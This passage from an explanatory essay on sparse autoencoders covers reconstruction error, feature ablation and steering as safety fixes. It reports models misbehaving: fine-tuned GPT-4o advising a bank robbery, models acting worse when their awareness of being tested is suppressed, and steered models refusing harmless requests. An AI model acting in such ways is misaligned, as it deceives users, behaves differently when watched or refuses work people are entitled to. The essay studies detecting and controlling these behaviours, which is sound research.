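$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The other measure is how much the model's loss in predicting the next token rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a fall in that probability from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.69.

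The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, the second is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common, so the total variance is 100 + 1 = 101. Later layers use only the second number, to choose between "is" and "are". The model gives the right verb a probability of 0.9 if the second number is intact and 0.5 if it is set to zero.

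| What the SAE rebuilds | Unexplained variance | Probability of the right verb | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers | 0% | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Only the first | 1% | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Only the second | 99% | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The SAE in the second row looks nearly perfect by the first measure, but it has lost all the model's information about the verb. Delisle and Tan found layers in which nearly all the variance lay along one direction, so this could easily happen in real models. A research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), reports a similar problem in middle layers. Explained variance looked better with scale because the activations varied more, but the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions less well.

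Prediction loss can also make a reconstruction look better than it is. Researchers often report "loss recovered", which compares the increase in loss from using the reconstruction with the increase from setting the activation to zero. If the loss is 3 normally, 3.5 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros, the reconstruction recovers 1 − 0.5/7, or 93 percent. Yet a rise of 0.5 means that the probability of the right token typically falls by 39 percent.

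The loss also doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong tokens. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first is correct. If the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the loss stays the same. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities, rises from zero to 0.42.

In real models, errors that look small can greatly change the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that the errors of their Pythia-70M SAEs made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance, yet removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the transcoder method behind the Dallas study. Its best transcoder for an 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5 percent. When the transcoder was used at every layer, the model's top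 prediction stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the model was very confident, and errors also accumulate from layer to layer.

### Are the errors worse than random ones?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee found, over 2 million tokens, that replacing an activation in GPT-2 Small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as moving it the same distance in a random direction. The effect was still more than twice as large when he edited the activation at only one token. Gurnee called the SAE errors "pathological" because they seemed to lie in directions the model was especially sensitive to.

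Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap but questioned the comparison with errors in completely random directions, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. They generated artificial activations with the same pattern of variation as real ones, and used the difference between two of these as the direction of the error. At layer 6, these errors changed the predictions about as much as the reconstructions did. At other layers, the two effects were generally closer than before, but the results varied considerably.

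SAE errors do about as much damage as a typical difference of the same size between two texts' activations, so they probably aren't unusually harmful. But this isn't very reassuring, because those differences carry the information the model works with.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions. These SAEs resemble the last row of the table, with large errors in the activation but small changes in the output. Steering with their features had no more effect than steering with features from ordinary SAEs, although one might expect their features to influence the model most.

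### What the error consists of

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) tested how well a linear formula could predict an SAE's error from the activation. If an SAE has no feature for some direction, its error will contain the activation's component along that direction, and a linear formula can predict that component perfectly. In the verb example, an SAE that rebuilds only the first number has the error $(0, x_2)$.

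Engels and colleagues studied 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They report that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector and over 90 percent of the variation in its size, though the figures for individual SAEs ranged from 15 to 72 percent for the vector and mostly from 70 to 95 percent for the size. Some SAEs make every reconstruction slightly too short, but this does not fully explain why the error is predictable. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, and the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

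Engels and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,000 to a million features on one layer of Gemma 2 9B and found that larger SAEs mostly failed on the same contexts as smaller ones. They could predict the size of a large SAE's error on each token fairly well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error on the same token by a constant.

The team then divided the error into three parts:

- **Absent features** are the part that shrinks as the dictionary grows.
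- **Linear error** is the part that a linear formula can predict but that would remain in a dictionary of any size.
- **Nonlinear error** is the part that a linear formula can't predict.

For SAEs with about 60 active features per token at that layer, the unexplained share of the variance closely followed the curve $0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$, where $W$ is the number of features. The nonlinear part stayed at about 0.122. These figures imply the following breakdown, in percent of the variance:

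| | 16,384 features | About 1 million features | Unlimited features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 12.5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Linear error | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Nonlinear error | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Total | 31.1 | 21.9 | 18.6 |

The figures in the last column are correct only if the trend continues indefinitely, and in some other layers the nonlinear part fell slightly as dictionaries grew. But if the breakdown is roughly right, features missing from the million-feature dictionary account for only about 15 percent of its error, and most of the rest will remain however many features researchers add.

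Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear error. When they trained a new SAE on each kind of error, the one for the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear error. Its features were also slightly harder to label, but both differences are small. Each kind of error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error isn't harmless noise.

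One possible source of the error is the SAE's rule for calculating feature strengths. Replacing that rule with a slower method that searches for the best strengths, while keeping the same dictionary, reduced the total error a little but hardly changed the nonlinear part. A poor rule therefore can't explain most of the nonlinear error.

Activations may also contain dense structure, meaning small amounts along very many directions at once. An SAE that can use only 60 features at a time has to leave most of this out. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes dense structure as a proposed but unconfirmed explanation. It also notes that curved representations needn't leave a permanent error, because adding features lets an SAE approximate a curve more and more closely, as with the concept on a circle in the last section.

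Experiments with artificial activations also suggest that a list of features leaves something out. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built activations out of SAE features and compared them with real ones. Real activations usually sit on plateaus, where a small change has little effect on the output. The artificial activations lacked these plateaus, even when the researchers matched the statistics of real features. The researchers concluded that real activations are more than "bags of SAE latents", or unstructured collections of features. However, the artificial activations may have lacked plateaus only because they combined features in ways that the model never does.

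### Errors as parts of a circuit

Marks and colleagues' circuits contain error nodes as well as features. Researchers can measure how much of an effect passes through the error nodes but can't label them.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much the reconstruction leaves out. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that travels from the prompt entirely through features. The second score is stricter because a path with even one error node doesn't count. If features supply 80 percent of the input at every step, only 64 percent of the influence travels entirely through features over two steps, and 51 percent over three.

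In graphs that Ameisen and colleagues give as representative, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. The cross-layer transcoder probably scored higher on replacement because its features can affect distant layers directly, which shortens the paths.

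Error nodes in these graphs have outputs but no inputs, so a researcher can't trace an effect back any further than one. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a program to steal passwords, in misspelt words with random capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. Unusual inputs may often cause this problem, since *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that SAEs often have larger errors on text unlike their training data.

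*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study from a research training programme, looked at what error nodes contribute to grammar in Gemma-2-2B. The model had to choose a plural verb after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers set the residual-stream error nodes at the last token to their average values in all but the last two layers. The circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right verb that the circuit preserves, fell to 0.13. With the error nodes still at their averages, restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 to their normal strengths raised it to about 0.8.

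Much of what the errors contributed therefore reached the output through features that the dictionary did contain. The errors might hold early stages of a calculation whose result becomes a feature only at layer 18, or ordinary features that the earlier SAEs missed. They must contain some information about the subject, because copying the errors from a sentence with a singular subject made the model favour the singular verb. Removing the errors might also produce unnatural activations from which later layers can't compute anything properly, but this can explain at most part of the errors' effect.

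### Why an ablation should keep the error

The usual ablation subtracts a feature's contribution from the original activation, which keeps the SAE's reconstruction error. An experimenter can instead replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, which also removes the error.

Suppose the model's preference for the right verb is 5 normally and 3 with the full reconstruction, and removing a certain feature always lowers it by 0.2. The first method gives 4.8 and the second gives 2.8. An experimenter who compared 2.8 with the normal value of 5 would wrongly attribute a drop of 2.2 to the feature. This mistake may also have affected Rodrigues and Kang's results.

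Comparing 2.8 with 3, the value for the full reconstruction, would give the right answer here. But in a real model, later layers might respond differently to a feature once the error is gone. Keeping the error lets us test the feature in the activation that the model produced.

The drawback of keeping the error is that it might contain another copy of the information the experimenter is trying to remove. Marks and colleagues found encouraging evidence in their grammar circuits. They eliminated Pythia-70M's ability to choose the right verb by removing only a few features, even with every error left in place, so the errors couldn't replace those features. With neurons, they had to remove hundreds to get the same effect.

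Adding the errors back also makes a replacement model automatically match the original on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore made the same edit in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew from layer to layer, partly because the replacement model holds the errors fixed, while everything in the original can respond to the edit.

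If an ablation keeps the reconstruction error, the size of that error may be only weakly related to how well the ablation works. Ma, Mei and Sala tested this with six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. They predicted the effect of removing several features by adding up the effects of removing each one alone, and counted how often the prediction had the wrong sign. The correlation between these mistakes and unexplained variance was between −0.11 and −0.01, depending on the behaviour. The correlation with the additivity residual was between 0.27 and 0.43, though this measure has an advantage because it captures how badly the same additive formula fits. The near-zero correlations with unexplained variance show that a more accurate SAE doesn't necessarily have features whose combined effects are easier to predict.

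### Predicting text better than the original

Replacing an activation with its reconstruction can improve a model's predictions. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B. For each token, they used only the layer whose activation seemed to matter most for predicting the next token. Their SAE's reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20, whereas those of an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. The loss also fell in three other models.

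The new SAE did worse on the other measures. It left 24 percent of the activations' squared length unexplained, compared with 13 percent for the TopK SAE, and its KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 495, compared with 109.

Zeng and colleagues attribute this to what the SAE leaves out. Its error was mostly at right angles to the direction that would most improve the prediction, and adding that part of the error back raised the loss by 0.33. The reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.44 on tokens that the original model already ranked first and raised it by 0.14 on the others, so it seems to make the model more confident in its existing guesses. The method uses the actual next token to choose the layer, but the result was the same when the researchers used the model's own top guess instead.

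This may be a useful way to improve predictions, but it isn't evidence that the SAE describes the model better, because a description should also reproduce the model's uncertainty and mistakes. When Zeng and colleagues adjusted the SAE to match the original model's predictions more closely, the KL divergence fell to 98 and the improvement disappeared. KL divergence is therefore a better test than loss in the dispute over realism.

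### Missing features or the wrong kind of model

Psychologists face a similar choice when a common-cause model fits badly. Suppose a model with one common cause predicts a correlation of 0.64 between insomnia and fatigue, but the measured correlation is 0.75. There might be a second common cause, such as chronic pain, or insomnia might cause fatigue directly. Adding a second hidden variable that affects only these two symptoms will correct the prediction in either case, so psychologists can't tell from the better fit which explanation is right.

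Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features, as Korznikov and colleagues showed in tests on artificial data. Heap and colleagues also often found similar reconstruction scores for trained and random networks. Even perfect reconstruction wouldn't be enough, because Delisle and Tan prove that if all activations lie along one line, two TopK SAEs can reconstruct them with no error while using almost completely unrelated directions.

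Reconstruction error has a different source from the unexplained variation in psychological questionnaires. People answer questionnaires carelessly or misunderstand them, so psychologists expect some variation that no common cause explains. Researchers read a language model's activations exactly, so the reconstruction error can't be measurement noise, although it may include content that later layers never use.

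Realists can point out that part of the error behaves like missing features. It shrinks as dictionaries grow, and Marks and colleagues noticed that less of the total effect passed through error nodes when the SAEs were better. But Ameisen and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding features, and in Engels and colleagues' breakdown, more than half of the error in the largest dictionary is nonlinear. These results are a serious problem for the claim that activations are only sums of a few features, but a much smaller one for the claim that a particular feature is one of the model's own variables. A dictionary can correctly identify a "Texas" feature and still leave out a fifth of the activation.

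## Steering and ablation as safety fixes

A developer who wants to stop a model from lying may not care whether the dictionary is complete, as long as removing one feature works. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells customers they can't have refunds when they can. The developer finds a feature labelled "deception" that fires during these lies and ablates it in every conversation. Whether this stops the lies depends on what the feature is.

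Let the feature's direction be (0.6, 0.8) and its strength $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. In conversations A, B and C the activations are (2.4, 3.2), (4, 2) and (6, 0.5), so the strength is 4 each time. Ablation subtracts (2.4, 3.2) from each, which leaves (0, 0), (1.6, −1.2) and (3.6, −2.7). The table shows what happens to the lies under four possible rules.

| What the feature is | The chatbot lies if | A | B | C |
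|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ is above 1 | stop | stop | stop |
| One of several interacting parts | $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ plus a second part is above 1 | continue | continue | continue |
| Composite | $x_1$ is above 1 | stop | continue | continue |
| Coarse cause with a limited range | $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ is above 1, or $x_1$ is above 3 | stop | stop | continue |

In the second row, the other part might be the chatbot's estimate of what the customer already knows. It might contribute 3 before the feature is removed and 2 afterwards, which is still enough for the chatbot to lie. Similarly, treating insomnia may leave the rest of a depression in place.

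A developer who tested only conversation A would see the lies stop in three of the four rows. Testing conversation B as well would reveal the composite, but wouldn't distinguish a common cause from a coarse one. That distinction matters mainly when customers write something unusual, as people who want a model to misbehave tend to do.

Even if a feature is a common cause of lying, ablating it can prevent only the lies it causes. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' party game, the deception features were inactive during most of the lies, so ablating them would have had no effect on those lies.

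### Persona features

Some of the best evidence that features can work as safety controls comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on code with security holes made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues got the same effect with bad advice. After they trained the model on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

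They looked for the features behind this in four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that can bring out misaligned answers, and compare each feature's average strength.
2. Take the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that grew most.
3. Steer the original model with each one, and keep those that produce the most misaligned answers while at most 10 percent of answers are incoherent.
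4. Subtract the same directions in the misaligned models and check that misalignment falls.

Ten features remained. The most effective, which the team calls the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation during fine-tuning also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error.

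This is much better evidence than a single demonstration, because the same direction worked when added and when subtracted, and in models trained on different kinds of bad data. But the team chose the features by their effects on the same 44 prompts, which may exaggerate those effects. Subtracting a direction, unlike removing a feature, can also push the feature's activation past zero and the model towards the opposite behaviour, so it doesn't show that the model needed the feature to misbehave.

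The ten features also seem to differ too much to be copies of one common cause. Their directions were more alike than those of random features, but not equivalent, and they had different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. No single feature exactly reproduced the misbehaviour of any fine-tuned model. The "misaligned persona" may therefore have several parts. If a developer removed only the most effective one, the model could make fewer illegal recommendations but still make medical errors.

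### Removing a bias from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used ablation to remove a specific fault. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could label every training example correctly by learning gender alone. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

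They built a circuit of the features that the classifier relied on, read the texts on which each feature fired, and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to its task. In Gemma-2-2B, they ablated 43 of the 46 features. They then retrained the last step of the classifier on the same biased data, keeping the ablations in place.

| Gemma-2-2B, percent | Answers that match profession | Answers that match gender | Accuracy for the worst of the four groups |
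|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Chosen features ablated | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Chosen features ablated, then retrained | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it about half the time, so the ablation removed nearly all of the bias. In Pythia-70M, accuracy for the worst group rose from 24.4 to 76.0 percent with ablation and to 89.0 percent with retraining.

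Retraining the classifier after ablation helps even when the data is biased. Suppose the classifier's score is $3g + p$, where $g$ is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, $p$ is 1 for signs of a professor and −1 for signs of a nurse, and a positive score means "professor". A female professor scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the classifier labels her a nurse. Ablating $g$ leaves a score of 1, which is right but weak, and a little noise could reverse it. Retraining can then raise the weight on $p$, but it can't restore the effect of $g$, because the classifier no longer receives it.

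This fix requires only that the 43 features together carry most of the gender information the classifier uses and little of the information about the job. No single feature has to be the model's variable for gender, so a set of composites could work. Neurons did much worse, with 5.6 percent accuracy for the worst group when the team used the balanced data to pick the 43 neurons most responsible for the bias and set them to their averages. A rival method without SAEs, which sorts biographies by their similarity to a list of concepts, reached 86.7 percent.

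### Fine-tuning with a concept ablated

Casademunt and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in 2025, under the name concept ablation fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowers the loss by whatever route is available. A model that has to produce insecure code could learn to write insecure code, or it could learn to act like a villain, who would write such code among other things. The method removes the villain's direction $d$ throughout training, so that learning to act like one no longer helps:

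$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\, d$$

This removes the activation's entire component along $d$, even when it is negative. For the activation (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), it leaves (0, 0), whereas ablating the SAE feature in the first section's example left (0.3, 0.4).

Casademunt and colleagues reported about a tenfold fall in misaligned answers, with no loss of performance on the training task. The approach tries to change what the model learns rather than suppress what it has already learned. Users have to guess beforehand which concepts the model might wrongly learn, and they can only choose concepts that are in the dictionary.

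### Steering in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what safeguards it has. In its recent cards, Anthropic uses features more often to test models than to fix them.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) covers one such test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, certain features became active when the model read emails meant to tempt it into blackmail, which suggested that it recognised the scenario as artificial. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *Tim Hua's Shortform* adds that the researchers steered with both SAE features and directions built from contrasting pairs of sentences, such as one presenting a scenario as real and one presenting it as fiction.

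The result is a reason for caution about safety tests, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may behave worse elsewhere. Even with the suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. Steering also affects more than its target, so some of the extra misbehaviour could have come from those side effects.

Steering a feature can also have effects that the feature's label doesn't suggest. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering towards positive emotions reduced the model's deliberation and led to more destructive actions. A developer who amplified "calm" or "happy" as a precaution might have made such actions more likely.

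Anthropic has announced steering as a safeguard in a released model at least once. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at first described a measure to stop the models from helping others develop frontier models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company would alter queries and steer the model in a narrow set of cases without telling the user. After strong objections, it replaced this within 48 hours with a visible switch to a weaker model. Critics objected to the secrecy, not the steering's accuracy, and this kind of steering doesn't require an SAE.

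### SAE steering against simpler methods

The successes so far involved features that researchers carefully selected. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well SAE features work for concepts in general. They took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency.

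The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. A model that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore score badly.

Wu and colleagues also tested detection, which they scored as the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. Guessing scores 0.5.

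| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting was over five times as effective as SAE steering. Even the difference between two averages, which takes almost no effort to compute, did better than SAE steering. In the last two rows, choosing features with labelled examples made them far better detectors but slightly worse controls. This matters for the dispute over realism because, if each feature were the model's own variable for its concept, the best detector should usually have been a good control as well. Wu and colleagues partly blame poor automatic labels.

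*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that the benchmark used the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. One feature in an early layer activated on "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in a later layer that promoted "hair" could steer a story towards a girl with messy hair.

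To find output features, they amplify each feature on a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and check whether the words that its direction favours become likely. This takes one run of the model per feature. Keeping only features that scored well raised the average steering score in Gemma-2-9B:

| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
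| Arad and colleagues, best output features | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selecting features better closed about four-fifths of the gap between the paper's own unselected features and LoRA at layer 20, and about two-fifths at layer 31. Prompting still performed far better. Part of the improvement over the original benchmark was present before selection, as the second row shows.

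Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also came close to LoRA. They labelled features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned each feature's strength separately. Features chosen only by when they fired steered surprisingly well, and adding Arad and colleagues' output test helped only a little. So better labels may matter as much as the kind of feature. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless call steering "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products.

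Both rebuttals show that a dictionary contains some good controls, but a developer worried about deception needs a good control for deception specifically. The averages for selected features leave out concepts that had no suitable feature. Using several features at once may sometimes help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering, and that when the dictionary has split a concept into several features, including those features may help.

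### What else changes

Steering a model towards safety can do a lot of harm to its other behaviour. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) identified the features that were active when Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They tested these features on other dangerous requests and chose the one that most reliably increased refusals. They then fixed its strength at 10 or 12 in every conversation.

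| Percent | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Correct on general knowledge | Correct on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58 | 6 | 69 | 83 |
| System prompt about safety | 70 | 18 | 68 | 84 |
| Feature fixed at 10 | 91 | 41 | 59 | 70 |
| Feature fixed at 12 | 96 | 68 | 36 | 36 |

If 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe, fixing the feature at 12 would, at these rates, make the model refuse about 38 more unsafe requests and about 6,200 more harmless ones. In actual use it would probably refuse fewer harmless requests than that, because some of the harmless requests in this test imitate attacks on the model.

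When the model failed knowledge and mathematics questions, it gave wrong answers rather than refusing, and on the multiple-choice questions it picked C far more often than any other answer. Amplifying a feature for philosophy also hurt performance, sometimes more than amplifying the refusal feature did, and led the model to say that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, a milder edit to a refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe requests from 60 to 80 percent but lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 68 to 59 percent.

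Steering a composite would be expected to cause these side effects, but steering a genuine variable too strongly could also cause them by disturbing how later layers process everything else. O'Brien and colleagues do not commit to either explanation. They suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a request as potentially harmful, which would spare most harmless conversations but would not reduce the side effects when steering is applied.

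Developers may be able to predict which features will have side effects when steered. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four language models. Duan measured how consistently steering each feature affected the output across texts, and how much it disturbed other features relative to that effect. Simple properties of a feature, such as how many others point in similar directions, predicted these results better than how often or how strongly it fired. Features that Duan expected to steer cleanly did better on both measures in GPT-2 Small, but only on consistency in Pythia-70M and only on disturbance in Llama 3.1 8B. The best predictors also differed between models, so developers would have to find them again for each one.

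Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, report that behaviour suppressed by editing SAE features can return while the edit is still in place, largely through the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't capture.

### Detecting, controlling and explaining

A feature that only summarises other things is often good enough for monitoring, even when it is useless for other purposes, as long as those things keep occurring together. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was already clearly stronger when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad. Their misalignment test still gave a score of zero at that point, and detected a problem only at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature would have been a useful early warning whether or not it was one of the model's own variables.

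Anthropic monitors training in a similar way. *Section 4b*, another online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, describes a system that samples transcripts and flags those in the top 1 percent for features such as deception or reward hacking (getting credit for a task by cheating). The system then groups the flagged transcripts and filters them for worrying behaviour. A missed case could do much more harm than a false alarm, which takes some checking.

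Controlling a behaviour requires an edit that changes it, and a feature that tracks the behaviour may not provide one. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can be interpretable and causally relevant without offering a stable direction for steering. An edit can also work without anyone knowing which variables it changes. Wang and colleagues reversed most of the emergent misalignment by fine-tuning the model on 120 examples of secure code, which left a misalignment score of 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning on 120 correct answers about health, which had nothing to do with code, left a score of 0.5 percent.

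The two repaired models had almost identical misalignment scores, but the one trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. That training seems to have suppressed the general misbehaviour while leaving more of the original fault in place.

An explanation is useful here because developers can't test a fix on every kind of conversation that will occur. They have to predict what it will do in conversation C from what it did in A and B, and that prediction depends on which row of the first table is right.

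### Tests for a proposed fix

The findings so far suggest nine tests for anyone who proposes to make a model safer by removing or amplifying a feature:

1. **Set the terms beforehand.** Choose the texts, the size of the edit and the measure of success in advance, so that nobody can explain away a failure as Sofia did in the imaginary conversation with Omar.
2. **Beat fair comparisons.** Use random directions that disturb unrelated text equally, and also directions built in the same way as the one under test, which were the harder comparison for Luo and colleagues' sycophancy direction.
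3. **Compare texts on which the feature is equally strong.** If ablation works on some and not on others, the feature is probably a composite.
4. **Look for the behaviour where the feature is silent.** Ablation can't affect those cases, and Tian and colleagues' results suggest that a good label doesn't rule them out.
5. **Vary the dose and remove related features together.** Removing one at a time can hide redundancy, and self-repair can mask a feature's contribution.
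6. **Repeat the fix with another dictionary.** The size of the effect can depend on the dictionary, as it did for Cho and colleagues' "al" features.
7. **Leave the reconstruction error in place.** The error can carry information about the behaviour, so a fix that works only on the SAE's reconstruction may fail in the actual model.
8. **Run whole conversations.** A test of the next word would miss recoveries like those that McKenzie and colleagues saw under steering.
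9. **Count the costs against a simpler fix.** In O'Brien and colleagues' test of attacks spread over several messages, a system prompt cut the average success rate from 56 to 29 percent, and the refusal feature at its higher setting cut it to 33 percent. The prompt barely affected general knowledge, while the feature nearly halved the model's score.
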